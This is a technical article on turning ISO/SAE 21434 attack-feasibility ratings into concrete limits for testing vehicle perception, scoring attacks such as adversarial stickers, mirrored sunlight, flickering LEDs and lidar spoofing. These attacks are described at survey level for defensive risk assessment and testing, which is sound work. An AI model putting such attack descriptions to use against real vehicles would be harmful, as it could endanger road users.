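# Turning ISO/SAE 21434 attack-feasibility ratings into physical attack limits for vehicle perception tests

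## What the standard rates and what a perception test must limit

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is an international standard that gives manufacturers and suppliers a common procedure for finding, rating and treating the risk of attack. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, published it in August 2021. It applies to the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, from first concept to decommissioning, and prescribes no specific technology or solution.

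UN Regulation No. 155 also requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cybersecurity and a risk assessment of the whole vehicle before they can get type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle model for sale (Breier and Hou, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, 2026). The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will stay in use for some time. Krzeszewski, a co-convener of the working group behind the standard, expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years (*Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, 2025).

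Many of the vehicles this standard covers now rely on perception, which consists of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), plus the software that turns their signals into a list of objects, lanes and signs. An attacker can interfere with perception without changing the vehicle's code, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. An engineer testing a car against such attacks must decide how big the sticker may be, where it may go and how many designs the simulated attacker may try. ISO/SAE 21434 provides a method for rating how easy an attack is but sets no physical limits, so every mapping from its ratings to centimetres, minutes or milliwatts is a proposal and not part of the standard.

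### From asset to risk value

Analysts rate risk through a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). They first define the item, which is the component or set of components that performs a vehicle function, and then identify its assets. An asset is an object that has or contributes to value, and it has properties worth protecting, typically confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an attacker compromises one of these properties, the result can be a damage scenario, which is an adverse consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user. A threat scenario is the potential cause of the compromise, and an attack path is the set of deliberate steps an attacker takes to carry out the threat scenario.

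Each attack path gets an attack feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high, where high means easy for the attacker. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example rule is to take the highest rating. Each damage scenario gets separate impact ratings, from negligible to severe, for its safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences. Feasibility and impact together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

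An annex of the standard gives a worked example of this for a headlamp system, which turns the lamps on and off at the driver's request and switches from high to low beam when a camera detects an approaching vehicle. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce two of the annex's threat scenarios.

| Step | False lamp request | Blocked information about approaching cars |
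| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset and property | Lamp-request message; integrity | Approaching-car message; availability |
| Damage scenario | Headlamps go out at night at medium speed and the car hits a narrow fixed object, such as a tree | Headlamps stay on low beam at night |
| Threat scenario | A spoofed signal corrupts the lamp request | Denial of service |
| Attack path | Compromise the navigation computer over Bluetooth; send control signals from it; the gateway forwards them to the lamp switch | Plug a Bluetooth dongle into the diagnostic port; compromise the driver's phone; send messages through both to the gateway; flood the network |
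| Attack feasibility rating | Medium | Low |
| Impact rating | Severe (safety) | Moderate (operational) |
| Risk value | 4 | 2 |

The example's second column involves a perception function, but the attacker reaches it through the vehicle's network. No attack in the example involves holding anything in front of the camera.

The steps don't have to follow the order in the table. The contents list of the final draft, ISO/SAE's *ISO SAE FDIS 21434*, puts impact rating before attack path analysis. Either order gives the same result, because impact depends on the damage scenario and not on the attack path.

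The risk values come from an example matrix, which Marques and colleagues also reproduce:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For threat scenarios with a risk value of 1, ISO/SAE 21434 permits a manufacturer to skip conformity with the clauses on product development and cybersecurity validation, and with part of the concept clause. The manufacturer still has to treat the risk, though possibly with less rigour. So if an analyst rates a perception attack as very low in feasibility, even carelessly, and its impact is less than severe, the manufacturer may leave out the activities in which someone would have tested it.

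### The five factors and their points

The standard requires a feasibility rating but does not prescribe a method. Its impact and feasibility tables, like the headlamp example, are in annexes that ISO/SAE marks as informative, meaning they are guidance and a manufacturer can conform without them. The feasibility annex offers three approaches. One uses the attacker's distance to the target, and another uses the exploitability metrics of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The third, the attack-potential approach, is the only one with separate ratings for time, skill, information, access and tools.

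Attack potential is the effort and resources that an attack requires. The idea comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a method for evaluating the security of IT products. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains its five factors. Elapsed time is the time an attacker needs to identify the vulnerability and carry out a successful attack. Expertise is the attacker's skill and experience. Knowledge is what the attacker must know about the item or component. Window of opportunity covers the type and duration of access. Equipment means the tools for discovering and exploiting the weakness.

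The example values below are those that Breier and Hou give from the 2021 edition.

| Factor | Levels and points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | At most 1 day: 0; at most 1 week: 1; at most 1 month: 4; at most 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
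| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

The analyst picks one level per factor and adds the points. More points mean a harder attack and therefore a lower feasibility rating. A sum of 0–13 gives a high attack feasibility rating, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

One of the hardware attacks that Breier and Hou score disturbs a control unit's supply voltage for an instant, so that the unit skips the check that guards its memory. For someone developing the attack from scratch, they assume up to one month (4 points), an expert (6), public knowledge (0), unlimited access because the attacker works on their own unit (0), and specialized equipment (4). The total is 14, which gives a medium rating, but one point less would make it high. If the same person had to do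 the work on a stranger's car, with difficult access, the window of opportunity would add 10 points, and the total of 24 would give a low rating.

Elapsed time is the only factor that can pull a rating below high by itself. An attack that takes more than a month scores at least 17 points, and the high band covers 0–13. Each other factor alone stays within that band, with 11 points for strictly confidential knowledge, 10 for difficult access, 9 for multiple pieces of bespoke equipment and 8 for multiple experts.

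The table an analysis uses is also worth checking. Abouelnaga and Jakobs print the points from EVITA, an earlier research project on in-vehicle security, which gives "up to six months" 10 points instead of 17. Under the bands above, scoring 17 instead of 10 lowers the feasibility rating of any such attack by at least one level, unless the rating is already very low.

### Attacks on perception

A perception attack acts on the scene or the sensor from outside the vehicle. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys many such attacks, and the physical ones differ considerably in what the attacker has to make and carry.

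Many attacks use something printed or painted. An adversarial patch is a pattern designed to make a perception model misread an object, and designers usually create it by optimising the pattern on a computer against such a model. In one study in the survey, a patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. In another, altered stop signs consistently registered as something else. Attacks can also use the road surface. Patterns that imitate dirt have misled a lane-centring system into steering left, and natural-looking posters on the road have made camera-based detectors report objects that did not exist. In a similar attack on lidar, researchers set out 3D-printed polyhedrons that detection models mistook for vehicles.

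Other attacks change the lighting rather than the object itself. Researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier identified it as an 80 km/h sign. Shadows can have a similar effect. GhostStripe, a more technical attack, uses flickering LEDs. Many cameras record an image line by line, so the flicker appears as stripes in the image, while a person looking at the same scene sees nothing unusual. Attackers can also use electronic displays. A screen that shows a fake pedestrian can make a car brake hard, and one that shows a false speed limit can make it drive too fast.

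Blinding and sensor spoofing target the sensor directly. Blinding floods it with so much light or other signal that its output becomes useless. Sensor spoofing sends light, sound or radio signals into it to make it report something false. A common defence is to compare sensors with each other, assuming that an attacker will rarely fool two at once. The frustum attack undermines this defence by spoofing lidar points that are consistent with the camera image. The survey reports tests of the attack on three lidar-only designs and five models that combine camera and lidar.

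These categories overlap. A retroreflective patch, for example, is both a printed object and a light attack. It sends light back towards its source, so it is an inconspicuous sticker by day and becomes an attack only when the victim car's own headlights strike it at night.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) carried out a TARA for a camera-based perception module in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, and the steps applied without much difficulty. The assets they list include the integrity of the sensor data and the perception outputs. In one threat scenario, an attacker places a crafted object in the scene. In another, a sticker on a vehicle makes the neural network detect an empty road. They rate both scenarios as medium in feasibility and high in risk, and base the sticker's feasibility rating on the attacker's need for physical proximity.

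That is reasonable in a risk assessment, but a test engineer can't work out from it what to print. The sticker could be the size of a postcard or cover the whole tailgate, and the attacker could have had one attempt or a thousand.

### The perception attack budget

The engineer needs a perception attack budget, which is a stated set of limits on what a simulated attacker may know, build, place, emit and try in a perception test. This definition and the fields below are a proposal and are not part of ISO/SAE 21434. The last column gives example entries, with illustrative numbers that are not derived from any rating.

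| Field | What it limits | Illustrative entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artefact size and material | Dimensions, number and material of anything the attacker prints, paints or builds | One matt vinyl sticker, at most 20 × 20 cm |
| Placement | Where the artefact or emitter may go, and how precisely the attacker can position it | On the face of the sign, within 3 cm of the intended spot |
| Emitter class | Type, power, timing and distance of any source of light, sound or radio signals | Battery-powered LED lamp at 10 m or more; no lasers |
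| Access time | How long the attacker may work at the site or near the vehicle | One visit of 5 minutes |
| Number of trials | How many attempts the attacker may make before the one that counts | 500 in simulation, 3 on the road |
| Knowledge of the model | What the attacker may know or observe about the perception software | Final outputs only |

The attacks in the survey show why each field needs careful definition. A size limit should also specify material, because a retroreflective patch and a paper patch of the same size are different attacks after dark. The test has to include night driving with headlights on, or the material limit will not affect the result. An emitter class that covers only brightness would miss GhostStripe, which depends on the timing of the light. A budget that bans lamps and lasers would still allow the mirror, which emits nothing, unless the artefact field covers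 it.

The number of trials needs two entries because attempts differ so much in effort and risk. An attacker with a copy of the model can try thousands of patterns unnoticed on a computer, but each attempt at a real junction requires a trip and carries some risk of discovery. Simulated attempts take a tester so little effort that an optimiser left running overnight can easily give the simulated attacker far more practice than any real one would get.

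An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from full access to its internal parameters to seeing only its final outputs. Limiting this knowledge does not make the attacker harmless. Gupta and Passerone describe a study in which an attacker who saw only the final output still found an object that misled seven different 3D models when placed naturally in a scene.

### Effort needed and actions allowed

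An attack feasibility rating describes the effort an attack needs, while a perception attack budget defines what a tester may do. The analyst starts with a particular attack path, estimates five levels and arrives at one of four ratings. The test engineer starts with a rating, which may come from a TARA or may be a targeted attack feasibility, the rating the manufacturer wants the item to reach once its security controls are in place. The engineer then has to work back to a set of permitted attacks, which is the central difficulty because the rating alone does not determine one.

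An attacker profile assigns one level to each of the five factors. The table allows 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,280 profiles but sorts them into only four ratings. Even the exact sum is a weak guide to what an attacker can physically do. The voltage attack above came to 14 points with a month of work, an expert, specialized equipment and unlimited access. An attacker with one week (1), proficient skill (3), public knowledge (0), standard equipment (0) and difficult access (10) also comes to 14. In a perception attack, the first profile might be a specialist with a purpose-bought light source and unlimited time at the roadside. The second might be someone with an ordinary printer who gets a few seconds at the sign. Both are rated medium, but their physical limits would have almost nothing in common.

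Choosing the profile first solves part of this, but the levels still have no physical units. "Specialized equipment" adds 4 points regardless of the lamp's power, and no level of any factor corresponds to a sticker's area. Somebody has to choose these physical limits, and the choice determines whether the test result is meaningful. If the limits are too generous, the car may fail against an attacker the TARA considered unrealistic, and if they are too narrow, almost any car will pass.

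Using attack potential to limit testers has a precedent in IT security certification, the field the method came from. The evaluation manual of the Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, sorts attack potential into classes, of which Basic is the lowest. At one of the scheme's assurance levels, the evaluator need not test for vulnerabilities that take more than a Basic attack potential to exploit. An evaluator who finds one anyway reports it as a residual vulnerability, and the product does not fail because of it. For each reported vulnerability, the evaluator records the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment involved, with their point values.

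Using a rating to set a test boundary is therefore established practice, but the Common Criteria method depends on a list. The evaluator collects potential vulnerabilities, estimates the attack potential of each, and tests those below the threshold. A perception test has no comparable list to start from. A patch can be any size, at any angle, in any position and under any light, and a 10 cm patch may do nothing while a 60 cm patch hides a car. The tester has to search a continuous range, and a points total does not show where that range should end.

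## Describing the attack path and choosing a rating approach

In a TARA, analysts rate attack paths, so they have to describe a perception attack as a path before scoring it. Breier and Hou describe a path as starting from an entry condition and ending with the violation of an asset. According to Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, the description also has to name the weaknesses an attacker could exploit and explain how exploiting them would bring about the threat scenario.

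The attack path "an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign" is too short to rate. It leaves out the design of the pattern, which is probably most of the work, and the error the camera system has to make.

### The steps of a perception attack

Most physical perception attacks fit the seven proposed steps below. The example is a printed sticker that stops a car from recognising a stop sign.

| Step | In the sticker attack | What the description should state |
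| --- | --- | --- |
| Study the model | The attacker examines a donor unit, which is a vehicle or component of the same type that they can study without time pressure | Which model, and what the attacker can observe of it |
| Design the artefact | Software optimises a pattern until the model misses the sign | Number of attempts, in simulation and on real signs |
| Make it | The attacker prints the pattern on vinyl | Size, material and printer |
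| Place it | The attacker sticks it on the sign | Position, precision and time at the site |
| Wait for a vehicle | The attacker leaves, and the sticker affects any car with the same model | Whether the attacker has to be present |
| Cause the misreading | The car fails to detect the sign as it approaches | Distance, speed, light and how long the error lasts |
| Produce the damage | The car enters the junction without stopping | Which damage scenario follows |

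Strictly, the attack path ends at the misreading, because the perception output loses its integrity there. The damage is still worth recording because testers need to know what counts as a successful attack. Missing the sign in one video frame may not affect the car, but missing it for three seconds may cause a crash.

The last two steps involve no work by the attacker, so they add no points. The five factors measure the attacker's effort, which doesn't depend on traffic, so the feasibility rating stays the same even if the junction is usually empty.

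Other attacks use the same steps differently. Someone spoofing a lidar has to be there with the equipment when the car passes, so placing and waiting become one much riskier step. Different attacks often share their early steps, since the same study of a model could lead to a sticker, a poster or a projected image. According to *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022), listing separate paths from every attack surface to every asset can produce a very long list. An attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attack goal into smaller steps, makes these paths easier to manage by merging their shared parts.

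### Combining the steps into one rating

Analysts often rate each step and then combine the results, and published methods do this in different ways. The choice matters more than it might seem. Suppose an analyst gives the sticker attack these points from the 2021 table, with levels chosen only for illustration:

| Step | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
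| Study the model (2 weeks) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Design the pattern (1 week) | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Make it (1 day, specialized printer) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Place it (short visit to the sign) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Four ways of combining these rows give four different ratings:

| Convention | Calculation | Sum | Attack feasibility rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest step | Study the model | 10 | High |
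| Highest level of each factor | 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 | 18 | Medium |
| Sum within each factor, up to that factor's maximum | 5 + 8 + 0 + 4 + 4 | 21 | Low |
| Sum of all steps | 10 + 7 + 7 + 4 | 28 | Very low |

Dantas and colleagues rate an attack path by taking the highest level of each factor across its steps. If one step needs an expert and another needs only a proficient attacker, the path needs an expert. They rate the feasibility of a three-step attack on the headlamp system as high, the same as each of its steps. With the 2021 points, the path scores 13, the highest score still rated high. Adding up the points for the three steps instead would give 26, which is rated very low.

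Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, describe a tool that uses language models to build and rate attack trees. They say that the hardest step determines the feasibility of a path. However, their detailed rules use five separate scores, one per factor, and seem closer to the method of Dantas and colleagues. Someone implementing the rule in software could easily miss this difference, which changes the rating in the sticker example from medium to high.

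*Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) adds the values within each factor when an attack takes several steps, and caps each total at the factor's maximum. This makes long paths look harder, but it also produces odd results, as in the sticker example, where one expert who works on two steps and then does some printing counts as more than one expert.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2020) gives guidance on applying the Common Criteria when certifying secure hardware. It requires evaluators to rate the entire attack path and forbids them to rate each step separately and sum the points.

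For perception attacks, the highest level of each factor across the attack steps seems the best starting point. Rating only the hardest step leaves out the printer and the chance to reach the sign that the attacker also needs. The attacker can reuse skill, knowledge and equipment, so the rating should not count them twice when two steps need them.

Elapsed time accumulates across the steps of an attack, so the analyst should add up the days before looking up the points. If studying the model took three weeks and designing the pattern took two, each step alone would fit within a month and score 4. Together they take five weeks, which scores 17. This raises the total from 18 to 31 and lowers the feasibility rating from medium to very low.

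Expertise has an exception too. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) tells evaluators to use the highest level of expertise in the path, and to choose "multiple experts" only when the attack needs experts in strictly different fields. A laser attack that needs both a machine-learning specialist and an optics specialist might meet that condition, but a sticker attack probably doesn't.

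Once each path has a rating, the threat scenario takes the rating of the easiest one. If the sticker comes to 18 points and a projected image that hides the same sign comes to 12, the threat scenario's attack feasibility is high, however well the car resists stickers. Steps within a path combine the opposite way, because an attacker has to complete every step of a path but needs only one path. Because the easiest path sets the rating, leaving out a path can make the threat scenario look harder to carry out than it is.

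### Three ways to rate a physical attack

All of this assumes the attack-potential approach. The standard's two other example approaches take less work but have a serious problem with physical attacks.

In the attack-vector approach, the feasibility rating is based only on where the attacker has to be. Feasibility is high for a network attack, medium for an attack from an adjacent network, low for a local attack and very low for a physical attack.

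The CVSS approach uses more information, but it reaches the same result. It calculates an exploitability score:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker needs on the system, and U for whether a user has to do something. Easier attacks have higher values. In version 3.1 of CVSS, a physical vector has V = 0.20. The other values are highest when the attack is simple (C = 0.77), needs no privileges (P = 0.85) and needs no help from a user (U = 0.85). The highest possible score for a physical attack is therefore:

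E = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91

The approach rates every score up to 1.05 as very low, so no physical attack can get a higher rating. Even with every other factor at its maximum, V would have to be about 0.23 for the score to exceed 1.05. Breier and Hou give maximum scores of 2.52 for a local vector, 2.84 for an adjacent one and 3.89 for a network one. A typical hardware attack with high complexity scores 0.52.

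Under both approaches, an attack using a laser system that took a team of experts a year to build gets the same rating as one using a can of spray paint. With that rating, the manufacturer can skip much of the testing unless the impact is severe. The standard's example for choosing a cybersecurity assurance level, which determines how rigorous the security work has to be, also uses the attack vector. It gives physical attacks the lowest level available for each impact rating.

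A manufacturer still has to consider sensors in the risk assessment when attack feasibility is rated very low. Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155 lists threats that the assessment has to consider, including interference with sensors. Its entry on manipulating electronic hardware also includes tampering with the information a sensor collects, for example by using a magnet on a gearbox sensor. These entries don't mention cameras or altered road signs, so applying them to a sticker takes some interpretation. Breier and Hou argue that excluding all hardware attacks because they need physical access would contradict the regulation.

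#### Whether a sticker is a physical vector

A sticker on a public stop sign may not count as a physical attack under CVSS 3.1, which uses "physical" for attacks in which the attacker has to touch or manipulate the vulnerable component. The attacker touches the sign, but the vulnerable component is the perception software in a car that may be miles away at the time.

The other vectors don't fit well either. "Local" usually means the attacker already has some access to the system, such as a login, or gets a user to open a malicious file. "Adjacent" covers attackers who share a local network with the target or are within Bluetooth range. "Adjacent" is perhaps the closest match, since light from the sign also reaches the camera over a short distance, but its definition is about network protocols, which a sticker doesn't use.

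Under the attack-vector approach, the sticker attack's feasibility is very low if the analyst labels it physical, low if local and medium if adjacent. Pavlitska and colleagues rated their sticker medium, which matches "adjacent" in this scheme, not "physical". Two careful analysts could agree on everything the attacker does and still give ratings two levels apart.

#### What the attack-potential approach adds

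The attack-potential approach avoids this problem because it doesn't require a vector. In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) used it to rate 35 published attacks on camera systems, and the ratings for physical attacks varied widely. One attack that displays images to the camera needed full knowledge of the model, expert skill and several pieces of bespoke equipment, so its feasibility was rated very low. An attack that blinds the camera with light was rated high because it needed little skill, standard equipment and no knowledge of the system, and it worked from several metres away.

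These ratings required changes to the method. The study replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which the original researchers had tested the attack, and it left out elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit properties of the hardware. But it kept the standard's point bands. Elapsed time can contribute as many as 19 points, so leaving it out makes slow attacks look easier than they would under the full method. The study is good evidence that physical attacks differ widely in difficulty, but its individual ratings should not go straight into a TARA.

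For a perception attack budget, only the attack-potential approach has separate factors that a tester can turn into limits. Methods based on CVSS are also used for vehicles, including the one in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, which can also be used with other ratings.

### How the attacker changes the rating

This approach also has a weakness, because the rating depends heavily on who the analyst imagines carrying out the attack. Breier and Hou show this with an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a control unit while it checks whether its software is genuine. They rate the attack for a first attacker, who develops it, and for a follower, who repeats it from a published or shared procedure. They also vary the follower's access to the vehicle. The required knowledge is public in every case and scores 0.

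| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Window | Sum | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First attacker, unlimited access | 17 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower with their own car or a donor unit | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Follower in a workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower with a stranger's car | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 21 | Low |

Every row describes the same attack on the same control unit, yet the rows cover all four feasibility ratings. With a major impact, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4. Three of the four hardware attacks that Breier and Hou examined changed rating in this way. The exception was reading data through an open debug port, which was easy for everyone.

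Much of this happens because the bands are narrow. The medium band covers only 6 points and the low band 5. In these examples, a published procedure lowers the attack's score by as many as 16 points, and a change of access can raise or lower it by 10.

Knowledge of the target can have a similar effect. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attack related to lane keeping that works without a model of the vehicle. Removing the need for a model cut the attack potential from 21 points to 8 and raised the feasibility rating by two levels. The knowledge factor is worth at most 11 points, so the score for at least one other factor must have fallen too.

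Breier and Hou say that their reference values do not cover sensor spoofing, which needs its own interpretation of feasibility, so an analyst should not apply their 17 points for time or 4 points for equipment to a laser attack on a lidar. The underlying problem probably still applies, because spoofing a sensor also takes much less work once someone has published the timing and the parts list.

Schröder and Breier studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that a single value can't express an attacker's effort. That is a good reason to record the whole attacker profile next to the rating, for example "medium, for a proficient follower with a few minutes at the sign".

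### First attacker and follower

The smartcard industry deals with this problem by scoring the development of an attack separately from its repetition. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls the two phases identification and exploitation. Identification covers the effort to create the attack and show that it works, and it produces a step-by-step script. Exploitation covers the effort to repeat the attack on another card, and evaluators assume that a different person does this using the script.

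Each phase has its own points. The values for elapsed time are:

| Elapsed time | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under 1 day | 1 | 3 |
| Under 1 week | 2 | 4 |
| Under 1 month | 3 | 6 |
| Over 1 month | 5 | 8 |

The same amount of time scores more points in exploitation than in developing the attack, probably because someone has to develop an attack only once, but everyone who repeats it has to spend the exploitation time again. The evaluator adds the scores for the two phases. Once an attack technique is mature, the points for developing it no longer count. If the first attacker finds a master key that every card shares, exploitation scores zero.

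The method assumes the worst case, in which the first attacker shares everything. ENISA acknowledges that this isn't always realistic, since rival criminal groups may keep their techniques to themselves. The assumption is fairly reasonable for perception attacks, because many known attacks come from researchers who publish them.

Other fields have adopted the split. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) applies it to secure login software and notes that creating an attack generally takes most of the resources and skill. The points don't transfer as easily. According to GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a smartcard-style total of 15 or less earns a product no resistance rating, while in ISO/SAE 21434 a total of 15 already gives a medium attack feasibility rating.

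ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't separate the two phases. A simple way to add the distinction, proposed here, is to keep the standard's points and rate two attack paths. In the sticker example, the first attacker carries out every step and scores 18, which means medium feasibility. A follower downloads the finished pattern and only has to print and place it, which takes at most a day or two. If it takes no more than one day, the points are 0 for time, 3 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 4 for the window of opportunity and 4 for equipment, for a total of 11, which means high feasibility. The two totals should stay separate, because adding them would give 29 and make the attack look almost impossible.

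Both paths lead to the same threat scenario. Once a working pattern is public, the follower's path is easier, so it determines the rating. Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks for a follower unless there is evidence that an attacker must repeat the development work for each new unit. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, so a procedure has plenty of time to spread.

A perception attack budget needs limits for both people because they do different things:

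| Budget field | First attacker | Follower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the model | Whatever a donor unit or a similar public model reveals | The published procedure |
| Number of trials | Many in simulation, some on real signs | Few or none |
| Artefact size and material | Chosen during design, within the budget | Fixed by the procedure, with ordinary variation in printing |
| Placement | Measured carefully | Judged by eye |
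| Access time | Long at a private test site | Short at the real sign |

A budget that covers only the first attacker would miss people who have no expertise but can use someone else's pattern. If the budget covers only a follower, the tester needs an existing pattern to copy. Published patterns may target a different model, so a car that resists them might still fail against a pattern designed for its own software.

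The test can follow the same division. One team develops the attack within the first attacker's limits and writes down the procedure. People who took no part in the design then print and place the artefact within the follower's limits. If the attack works for the designers but not for the second group, the instructions may be incomplete, or the attack may need more precision than a follower can manage. The testers should find out which before concluding that the car resists the attack, since better instructions could quickly fix the first problem.

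## Limits on preparation: time, expertise and knowledge

Attackers do most of the work in a perception attack before they reach the road. Elapsed time, expertise and knowledge describe this preparation, and a tester must convert each into something countable, such as drive-pasts or pictures shown to a camera. ISO/SAE 21434 does not provide this conversion, so the three mapping tables below are proposals. They apply to both a first attacker and a follower, although a follower with a finished procedure will usually be in the top rows.

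### Elapsed time as a number of attempts

The limits should be based on what the attacker could get done in the time available, rather than on the number of days, because testers and attackers work at different speeds. A laboratory with a rack of graphics cards can do an attacker's month of computing overnight, but a team waiting for a slot on the proving ground may need a month for what an attacker does in a week.

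| Elapsed time (points) | Design rounds | Computing hours | Pictures shown to a donor unit | Outdoor trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1 day (0) | First version only, no revision | 24 | 8,600 | 0 |
| At most 1 week (1) | 2 | 168 | 60,000 | 10 |
| At most 1 month (4) | 10 | 720 | 260,000 | 50 |
| At most 6 months (17) | 60 | 4,320 | 1.6 million | 300 |
| Longer (19) | Tester sets and records a limit | Same | Same | Same |

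The numbers follow from four assumptions. The attacker has one graphics card, which runs day and night. An automated rig shows the donor unit a new picture every ten seconds and records its output. A design round takes three days, in which the attacker computes a pattern, prints it, tests it outdoors and revises it. Each round includes five drive-pasts. All four assumptions are easy to dispute, and testers who have better figures, such as a known round length of two days, should use those instead.

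The column for pictures covers only queries to the real product. Queries to a model on the attacker's own computer are much faster, and the computing hours already limit them. More graphics cards would multiply the computing hours, but they may also raise the equipment level. The Common Criteria evaluation manual gives hundreds of linked PCs as an example of specialised equipment.

These limits cover the whole path. If the attacker spends half the month studying the donor unit, only five design rounds remain.

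The table lists these quantities separately because a single number can't express an attacker's effort. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, based that conclusion on an attack on a neural network that classifies German road signs. The attack poisoned half of the training pictures, and accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps, 1,037 seconds of training and attack time, 9% of a desktop processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which have no common unit.

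A roadside attacker can't poison the training data, so these values don't apply to sticker attacks. They do show that an attack on a small model can take very little computing. Seventeen minutes of machine time is far less than the three days assumed for a design round, so for many printed attacks the limits on design rounds and outdoor trials will probably matter more than the limit on computing.

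### The jump after one month

The points for elapsed time rise slowly to 4 at one month, then jump to 17 for anything between one and six months. An attack that takes five weeks therefore scores the same as one that takes twenty-five weeks.

Suppose an expert (6 points) designs a sticker using public knowledge (0) and an ordinary printer (0), for a sign on a quiet road where access is easy (1). These four factors add up to 7. If the preparation takes 30 days, elapsed time adds 4, and the total of 11 gives a high attack feasibility rating. If it takes 35 days, elapsed time adds 17, and the total of 24 gives a low rating. If the impact is severe, the five extra days lower the risk value from 5 to 3.

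The path skips the medium rating because the gap between the two time levels is 13 points, while the medium and low bands together span only 11. Skipping medium is common. The other four factors can combine in 256 ways, and in 28 of them a one-month attack has high feasibility. If those 28 attacks take five weeks instead, 2 drop to medium, 17 to low and 9 to very low.

ISO/IEC 18045, the IT standard the approach comes from, has a finer scale. The scale's values appear in the Common Criteria manual, and the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms that the core 2022 texts match the corresponding ISO/IEC standards in content and technical wording. The table applies both scales to the sticker.

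| Preparation time | Points, ISO/SAE 21434 | Total and rating | Points, ISO/IEC 18045 | Total and rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1 day | 0 | 7, high | 0 | 7, high |
| At most 1 week | 1 | 8, high | 1 | 8, high |
| At most 2 weeks | 4 | 11, high | 2 | 9, high |
| At most 1 month | 4 | 11, high | 4 | 11, high |
| At most 2 months | 17 | 24, low | 7 | 14, medium |
| At most 3 months | 17 | 24, low | 10 | 17, medium |
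| At most 4 months | 17 | 24, low | 13 | 20, low |
| At most 5 months | 17 | 24, low | 15 | 22, low |
| At most 6 months | 17 | 24, low | 17 | 24, low |
| Longer | 19 | 26, very low | 19 | 26, very low |

The two scales agree at every level they share. ISO/SAE 21434 keeps five of the ten steps, and four of the five it drops lie between one month and six months. The jump after one month seems to be a side effect of shortening the table, since neither scale gives a reason to think that attacks become much harder just past that point.

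The Common Criteria manual also lets evaluators choose a value between two levels when a factor is close to a boundary. An evaluator could give the 35-day sticker 5 points for time, which would bring the total to 12 and keep the rating high.

Other published tables give different ratings. With the EVITA points that Abouelnaga and Jakobs print, the 35-day sticker scores 17, a medium rating. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, print a scale labelled ISO/SAE 21434 that gives one month 1 point, six months 4 and three years 10. On that scale the sticker scores 11, which returns it to a high rating. The values from Breier and Hou match ISO/IEC 18045 at every shared level, which is a good reason to prefer them, but an analyst who receives a rating from a supplier should ask which table produced it.

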